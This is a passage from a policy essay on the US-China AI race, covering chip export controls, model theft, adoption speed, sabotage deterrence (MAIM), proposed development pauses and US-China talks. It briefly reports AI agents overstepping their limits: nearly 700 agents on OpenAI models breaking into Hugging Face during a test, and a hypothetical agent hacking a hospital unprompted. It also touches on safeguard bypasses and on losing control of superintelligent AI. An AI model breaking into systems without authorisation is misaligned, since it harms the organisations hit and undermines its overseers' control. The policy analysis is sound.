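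The shortage of chips therefore makes theft a much better way to catch up than to take the lead. Russia is an even clearer example in the scenario, where it steals research secrets from American companies but can do little with them because it has no major AI project of its own.

A stolen model could still be dangerous if the thief used it more aggressively than its owner did. A government could remove the model's safeguards and start using it for hacking while the American company was still testing it. But the United States would have the same model and more chips to run it on, so China would need to do lasting damage very quickly.

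Theft of AI technology may do more to stop any one country from dominating than to help another dominate. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. How well American companies protect their technology therefore affects both whether China can catch up and whether the United States could ever gain a decisive advantage.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

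A country with slightly weaker models could also gain by using them more widely, as China does in one of the two scenarios in Anthropic's policy paper. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. It published the paper on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

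In the first scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls and makes distillation much harder. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. American companies and government agencies use the time to fix security flaws in their systems, and most of the world runs on American AI. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety when it is well behind.

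In the second scenario, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing gets companies, ministries and the armed forces to adopt them faster than their American counterparts do. Chinese military hackers gain access to more foreign infrastructure. China uses American chips at home, so it can spare older chips for the cheap data centres that Huawei and Alibaba sell to poorer countries.

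Even this second scenario falls well short of a decisive advantage for China in Bostrom's sense, because the United States still has slightly better models and its own nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes that the competition has no finish line. It worries that neither side would have a secure lead, which would pressure both governments and their laboratories to skip safety precautions.

### Ding's reply

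Jeffrey Ding replied in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which challenges seven of the company's assumptions. He objects mainly to Anthropic's claim that a government could field new targeting, hacking or drone-coordination abilities in "weeks, not years". He found slow adoption in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for instance, took decades to change armed forces, and it mattered more for communication, transport and logistics than for spectacular weapons.

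He also doubts that China would be better at adoption. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, and his research finds that China's armed forces and industry share technology, facilities and staff much less efficiently than those in the United States.

Ding thinks Anthropic is creating a false sense of urgency. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and the company's scenarios are now set in 2028. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for export controls is weaker, because China would have more time to respond to them by building a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

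Which country can use a new AI ability first depends partly on how quickly its armed forces adopt it. Suppose a Chinese model is seven months behind an American one. If the American armed forces take 24 months to put a new ability into service and the Chinese take 12, China has it 19 months after the American model appears, five months before the United States. If both take one month, the United States has it seven months before China. A small lead in models therefore matters a great deal if Anthropic is right about speed, but very little if Ding is.

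### What the evidence says about adoption

Ordinary people have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity. As noted earlier, about 43% of the population in China and 31% of working-age people in the United States were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the Chinese public is slow to adopt AI.

For companies and governments, however, the Chinese estimate of cloud use cited earlier supports Ding, and Beijing's push to move organisations to the cloud suggests that officials see the same weakness. A company without good cloud systems or organised data can't easily let AI do its accounts or manage its supplies, even if all its employees use chatbots.

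The evidence on military use is thinner. Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces have bought commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with hacking. These purchases show strong interest, but not how well the systems would work in a war. The company's claim about weeks also rests on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where both sides have cut the time they take to develop and test weapons. Ding thinks people have exaggerated how much AI the drones there use. Few countries develop weapons under such pressure in peacetime, and even *AI 2027* predicts that Pentagon procurement rules will slow adoption.

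Hacking is the strongest example for Anthropic's view, because it requires no new factories or vehicles. The developers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A government that already employs skilled hackers could start using a similar model for attacks almost as quickly. Ding concedes that Chinese law might require a laboratory to give the government early access to the flaws its model found, though he considers the law ambiguous. He also reads the Firefox case as evidence that well-maintained software was already fairly secure, and he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

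A timescale of weeks is therefore believable for some cyber operations but not for the armed forces as a whole. Drones need batteries, spare parts and trained crews, and a commander has to trust a targeting system before using it in battle, so better adoption looks like the slowest way to gain a decisive advantage. Rivals would have years to notice and adopt the same technology themselves, and China doesn't yet have a clear lead in the kind of adoption that would matter most.

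### Would self-improving AI break the pattern?

A reader commenting on Ding's article objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI improving massively in a short time. The objection is serious because a sufficiently capable AI system might plan its own introduction, rewrite old software and train the staff, whereas electricity couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory. If a shortage of skilled people causes most of the delay in adopting AI, AI could remove much of that delay.

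Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers developed a software product without any code written by people. The engineers had to reorganise their work around the AI agents, and for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. A whole economy or army would have to make many more such adjustments. But the experiment also shows how fast AI is advancing, since nobody could have built the product this way a few years earlier.

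Even much better AI would not eliminate the delays in procuring and producing new weapons, as sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out. A superintelligence might design a better missile interceptor in a day, but a country would still need factories to build thousands of them. China's large manufacturing base could then be an advantage, perhaps one that outweighs its models being a few months behind.

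In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Their answers are weak evidence, because they were predicting the effects of a technology that didn't exist. But history is also a poor guide, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do research. Ding's view fits what has happened so far, while the case for Anthropic's faster timetable depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research.

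### A crisis over Taiwan

A shock could help one side even if its models didn't improve. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most American AI chips, and *AI 2027* assumes it will still make more than 80% of them in August 2027. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, American companies could lose most of their supply of new chips, while Huawei could still get chips from SMIC.

American companies would keep the chips they already had, so China would not immediately take the lead. By the estimates given earlier, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, compared with about 1.8 million in China. At Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, China would need about 14 years to close that gap, even if the United States got no new chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million a year in 2030, enough to close the same gap in about a year, though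 the American stock would also be much larger by then.

The shock would hurt China too, because its companies still rely heavily on American chips, many of which TSMC makes, and a war would disrupt the trade its economy depends on. American companies could also shift orders to factories elsewhere. Beijing would have to avoid defeat, limit the damage to its own economy and keep the United States from rebuilding its chip supply for several years, which makes this a very uncertain way to win.

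An American investment bust would be less dangerous for China, but would probably still leave the United States with far more chips.

Fear could still lead a government to act when its chances are poor. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a case in which the United States is about to reach superintelligence three months before China. If both sides believe that the winner will dominate, China has a strong incentive to do something dramatic first, such as attacking American data centres. Chinese officials in the AI 2027 scenario discuss moving against Taiwan for the same reason. A growing American lead could therefore make a crisis more likely.

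### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could prevent any country from trying to dominate the others. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If one country tried to build a superintelligence for itself, its rivals would fear that it would either succeed or lose control. Either fear would give them reason to disable the project, and the country would know this and hold back.

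A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage the work, for example by having an employee tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong, so the laboratory might not notice the interference. If sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power systems with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

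Protecting a large project against all this would be very difficult. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes relations between the major AI powers, whether or not those powers recognise it.

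The comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed because a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to know how far the rival has got. Satellites can count missile silos and see large data centres, but they can't see what the chips are being used for. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its AI researcher, so from the outside it might appear to be just answering customers' questions.

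It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A laboratory whose AI systems make its research 1.5 times as fast would probably not justify a missile strike, but one whose systems make it 50 times as fast might. In the scenario, going from the first level to the second takes about a year and a half, and the last step, from 25 to 50 times, takes only a month. A government could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial project if it acts early, or be too late if it waits for proof. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list monitoring rival projects and defining thresholds among the open-ended problems with no purely technical solution.

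Escalation is perhaps the most serious objection to deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing but warn that it could lead to military conflict. If laboratories became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, governments would have to threaten missile strikes instead. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft do little damage because the company has disconnected its main site from outside networks. The Pentagon later prepares plans to bomb Chinese data centres.

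Governments might also hesitate to carry out the threat. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Leaders may doubt their information, fear retaliation or hope the danger is smaller than it looks. A rival that expected such hesitation might continue despite the threat.

Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. But if the leader would otherwise have a decisive advantage for only a month or two, a delay of several months could prevent domination by giving a rival time to catch up.

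### What authoritarian rule changes

Authoritarian rulers have always needed police, soldiers and informers, some of whom may refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. The study of Chinese facial recognition described earlier found a similar effect on a much smaller scale. Police forces that bought the software later hired fewer people. If AI did most of the watching and punishing, a government might stay in power even after losing its officials' loyalty.

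Such a government could also act abroad with fewer constraints, since no independent court could stop it from using a new cyberweapon and no opposition party could demand an explanation. Even so, a democracy could probably use Chinese AI models without becoming authoritarian itself. Ding cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear that Chinese AI would spread authoritarianism to the earlier American belief that the internet would spread democracy. Countries such as Iran connected to the internet and remained authoritarian.

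A democracy with a decisive advantage would also be dangerous, because other countries could no longer restrain it and its own institutions might not know enough to do so. In *AI 2027*, only a small group at OpenBrain and a few dozen government officials know what the company's best model can do, so voters and judges could do little to restrain the project.

Chinese leaders may also be wary of the technology that could give them this power. They can punish a founder who becomes too independent, but they have no comparable way to control a model that behaves in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which is consistent with how briefly the five-year plan mentions artificial general intelligence.

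That caution might weaken if the American lead grows. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decisions may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built its Dead Hand system as a step towards automating the decision to launch. A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer to rely on a machine. His officials would have strong reasons to hide the machine's failures from him, so he might keep trusting it long after its engineers had stopped.

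## What the United States can do with a lead it may lose

The United States can try to lengthen its lead over China, or it can give up some of it by slowing down to make AI safer. Most proposals help with one of these and hinder the other, and several ways of lengthening the lead also conflict with each other.

### Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools

Export controls limit China's computing power now and its ability to make its own chips later. Anthropic and many members of both parties want to tighten them, and in December 2026 Congress was close to doing so. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to agree before the final votes.

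The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres, which could settle doubts about whether BIS may regulate chip rentals. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export. Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then apply US controls to foreign toolmakers such as ASML.

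The November rule on renting is already in force, although BIS will accept comments on it until 19 January 2027 (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). The separate Remote Access Security Act was still pending, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The three bills will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign the defence bill because he wants more defence spending. But a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's bill.

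American companies would lose little revenue at first, because Nvidia has already told investors to expect none from China. Allies have more to lose, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Congress softened the Match Act so that toolmakers can still service restricted machines in China if they get American permission. The Netherlands and Japan might cooperate less on other matters if Washington overrules them on export controls.

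China can also retaliate. In July, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). In September, the two governments were still trying to resolve American worries about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, thinks tighter controls will also undermine cooperation on safety, especially if chips that report how people use them become a way to verify agreements. He concedes that the controls may be justified despite this harm but wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

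### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia has long argued for selling China chips that are good but not the best, so that Chinese companies have less reason to support Huawei and the United States earns money from the sales. If all 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 sold for $30,000 each, they would bring in about $26 billion, and the government's 25% share would be $6.6 billion.

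These sales are the option under which Chinese state spending would matter most, because they would let China buy computing power it currently can't. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Chinese laboratories with enough H200s could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more. A cluster that cost $30 billion in the United States would cost $45 billion in China, and IFP assumed that Beijing would be willing to cover the difference with up to $15 billion in subsidies.

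The sales could also leave American buyers with fewer chips. H200s and Blackwells need much of the same memory, manufacturing capacity and packaging, so when these are scarce, making more H200s means making fewer Blackwells.

There is little evidence that selling American chips to China would create lasting dependence. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the chips' effect on China's AI development "huge, really huge" but dismissed the idea that importing them would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. China's restrictions on the H20 and H200 suggest that officials also want to avoid depending on American chips. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China, but a later administration could try the sales again. The AI Overwatch Act would not ban them, because the H200 is a generation older than the Blackwells.

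### Building more and using it sooner

The United States could speed up its own AI development instead of holding China back. The government could help American companies build more data centres by approving power stations faster, offering cheap loans or guaranteeing purchases.

This is an expensive way to gain time. The United States would need to make its compute advantage two to three times as large to lengthen a seven-month lead to 12 months, according to the earlier formula for converting compute into months. The four biggest investors already plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and China is increasing its spending too. Public money might mostly replace private investment that would have happened anyway, and taxpayers would share the losses if demand fell short. More compute would also bring dangerous abilities sooner unless companies used a substantial share of it for safety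 research.

Faster adoption costs less and would help even if the United States lost its lead in models. Anthropic wants democracies to adopt AI more quickly in their economies and governments, and the Trump administration promotes exporting American chips and models as a package. The commentary in ChinaTechNews argues that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones, though Ding's evidence on cloud computing suggests the opposite.

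A government can adopt AI faster in its own agencies, but it can do little to make companies reorganise their work. Its efforts to spread AI may also conflict with its own security rules. Exporting American AI means putting American chips in foreign data centres, and the November rule makes that harder in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Companies are also less likely to rely on a model if the government might suddenly restrict it, as happened in June 2026.

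### Keeping the best models from rivals

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

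Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented. Earlier rules covered a model's weights (its parameters) or its source code. This one treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had previously advised that remote access was not. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

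The episode shows how badly a sudden control can hurt American users. A permanent system could be more precise, for example by requiring companies to verify the identity of customers who want hacking-related abilities. But it would have to stop Chinese laboratories from buying access through intermediaries, which they have allegedly done with thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Action against distillation has a similar problem. Ding cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that Anthropic's broad description of distillation could hurt developers in the United States. Universities and small companies also train models on other models' answers, so a ban broad enough to cover every Chinese laboratory could also restrict many of them.

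Protecting a model's weights better has fewer drawbacks, because outsiders can test the model without having a copy. Withholding the model altogether would give Chinese laboratories less to copy, but outside researchers would find fewer of its faults and American companies would get less use from it.

### How long a pause could last

If the United States leads by L months and pauses for s months while China continues at its old speed, the remaining lead is L − s months. The table applies this formula to the range of measured gaps and to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks stricter controls could secure. A negative number means China would be ahead.

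| Lead before the pause | After 6 weeks | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | −2 | −8 | −20 |
| 7 months | 5.5 | 1 | −5 | −17 |
| 12 months | 10.5 | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| 24 months | 22.5 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. On the simple assumptions above, a seven-month lead is too short to provide even one extra year.

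Slowing down would give safety researchers no more extra time than stopping. If American laboratories worked at half speed, China would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. The Americans would meanwhile make progress that normally takes seven months, so safety researchers would gain seven months, the same as from a complete stop.

But China might slow down too, because its laboratories learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies kept building at full speed but held each new model back for another six months. If following American models saves Chinese laboratories about six months, the delay would set them back by roughly the same amount, and the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. Holding models back would leave more time for testing, but it wouldn't slow the development of dangerous abilities inside the laboratories.

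A limit on compute would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects this to shorten the American lead but not eliminate it, since each step forward takes several times as much compute as the one before. By the earlier formula, giving up half of all American compute would shorten the lead by three to five months and delay American progress by only about as much.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without an American lead to follow, which also suggests a rough upper limit for a complete pause. If a pause immediately took away everything China gains from following, it could last a little over a year before China caught up. In practice, Chinese laboratories would keep learning from models already released, so the limit is probably between seven and 14 months. A one-year pause might therefore be possible, but two years would be too long.

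### What Amodei and his critics propose

Amodei proposes lengthening the lead while slowing AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking tools, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures would benefit Anthropic commercially, though they also follow from his argument. They would have to work very well, since a two-year slowdown would use up even the longest lead Anthropic hopes for.

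His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside AI companies and check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. They may need government help to do this, because some coordination between competitors could be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

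According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, but Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, so a company that feared falling behind could abandon it without breaking the law.

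In November Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the essay, reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google had meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October. The delay therefore set Anthropic back against its American competitors but hardly affected the national lead.

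Amodei also wants Congress to limit how soon a new AI model can help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future ones, except for safety research. He proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. A laboratory that trained three such models in a row would wait six to nine months. If all its research stopped during each wait, the delay could use up the whole American lead. But older models could keep working, so the laboratory would lose less time than that.

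Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that this falls far short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, much longer than any plausible American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

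Lifland's plan accounts for the arithmetic better than Amodei's, but its opening pause is risky. If China used the time to catch up, the United States would lose part of the advantage it meant to bargain with. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit the loss. Amodei's plan carries the opposite risk, that a year or two will not be enough.

### Talks with Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol", particularly to keep the most capable models away from criminals and other non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two countries' only significant earlier agreement on AI was in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

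In September, Trump and Xi announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026).

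Such a channel could be useful after an accident. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers without being told to. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government unless Washington explained it quickly. This worry is realistic because in July 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

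Bessent set out broader aims before Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi, in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the direct channel. None would limit how fast either country develops AI, so they don't provide the slowdown Lifland wants.

People disagree about whether a bigger American lead would make a stronger agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks China would listen more if it were well behind. Chris McGuire, the analyst who estimated Huawei's output, observes that China is now close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks and partly supports Anthropic's view. But if China were far behind, its leaders might suspect that a slowdown was meant to keep it there, and Beijing's response to Amodei's essay shows that some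 already do.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. This might work for exchanges about testing or accidents. It would be much harder in talks about slowing AI development, because China would want to know whether the United States would keep restricting its access to chips while China slowed down.

### Whether racing is the greater danger

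Critics of the contest itself think trying to stay ahead could do more harm than losing the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies unimportant.

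*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of this worry. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care.

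The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. This is the model's enmity variable, e, which ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the most care the leader can afford is

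s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader's care is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that chance to 60%, and so does halving the enmity.

Under these assumptions, a bigger lead makes AI safer, as Anthropic claims. But if export controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, they would not make AI safer, because the leader's care would stay at 0.4. So the model gives some support to both Anthropic and Ding.

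In a model of an AI race, extra competitors can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much skill varies between teams. When each team knows only its own skill and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83% if the range of skill is no wider than the advantage a team gives up by being completely safe. If the range is ten times as wide, the same change lowers the chance from 1.3% to 0.5%. With more teams, the best one is likely to be more skilled, and when skill matters that much, it can usually win without cutting corners.

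Ding quotes this mixed result to question whether a large American lead would be safer. The result is weak evidence for his doubt because it concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. A better objection to Anthropic's argument is that the United States doesn't develop AI as one team. If OpenAI or Google is two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't safely use a seven-month national lead to take precautions unless the others do the same. That is a good reason for rules that apply to all American companies.

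In the model, teams also become more reckless when they know more about one another's abilities. Talks with China may therefore do more good if the two sides share methods for preventing accidents than if they reveal how close each is to a breakthrough. But verifying a slowdown would require some information about each side's progress.

Who wins still matters if the competitors differ in how careful they are. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests measure resistance to misuse, not whether a developer can keep control of its own systems, and the Hugging Face break-in involved American models.

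Anthropic itself may be adding to the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the company builds ever stronger AI to set an example of good safety practice, which encourages others to copy the practice but also to build faster. He thinks the benefit isn't worth the harm because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

### Keeping power in check at home

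The case for an American lead rests partly on the idea that elections, courts and a free press would restrain whoever controlled the technology. Some ways of protecting the lead would weaken these restraints.

In June a single letter from the commerce secretary took two of the country's most capable models away from all their users, before Congress or a court had considered whether the department had that power. The order also shows how American controls could start to resemble China's. China now restricts foreign travel by its leading AI researchers, and the first version of the order would have required a licence for foreign researchers in the United States to use their employers' models. The United States relies heavily on these researchers, and making such a rule permanent would give them a reason to leave.

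The Nvidia affair raises similar questions about personal power. Nvidia's board ruled out bringing Jensen Huang back as chief executive, then reversed itself, saying it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. His administration also decides which chips Nvidia may export and has negotiated a share of the revenue from some of them. ChinaTechNews argues that every American safeguard now depends on the discretion of whoever is president.

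Amodei's speed limit would give officials another power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy, but not how to make the officials who could stop it trustworthy. Le Pogam also expects large laboratories with many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour. As the head of a smaller AI company, he has an interest in lighter regulation, but both problems he describes are real.

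The main difference between these US measures and China's is that China's are harder to challenge. A customer could sue over the June order, a congressional committee published the chip licences, and the public can comment on the November rule. The AI Overwatch Act would go further by giving Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, making it harder for a president to relax them alone.

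Secret control of the best models would threaten this, especially if one office could decide who used them and nobody outside could find out why. Public money for data centres or chip factories does not in itself pose that danger. Congress could reduce the danger by giving emergency powers an end date, requiring officials to publish their reasons and guaranteeing companies a quick court hearing. Outside evaluators who reported to Congress as well as the president would also make it harder for a small group to hide what the models can do. These checks would sometimes delay an urgent decision, but by the arithmetic above, a few weeks' delay would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead.
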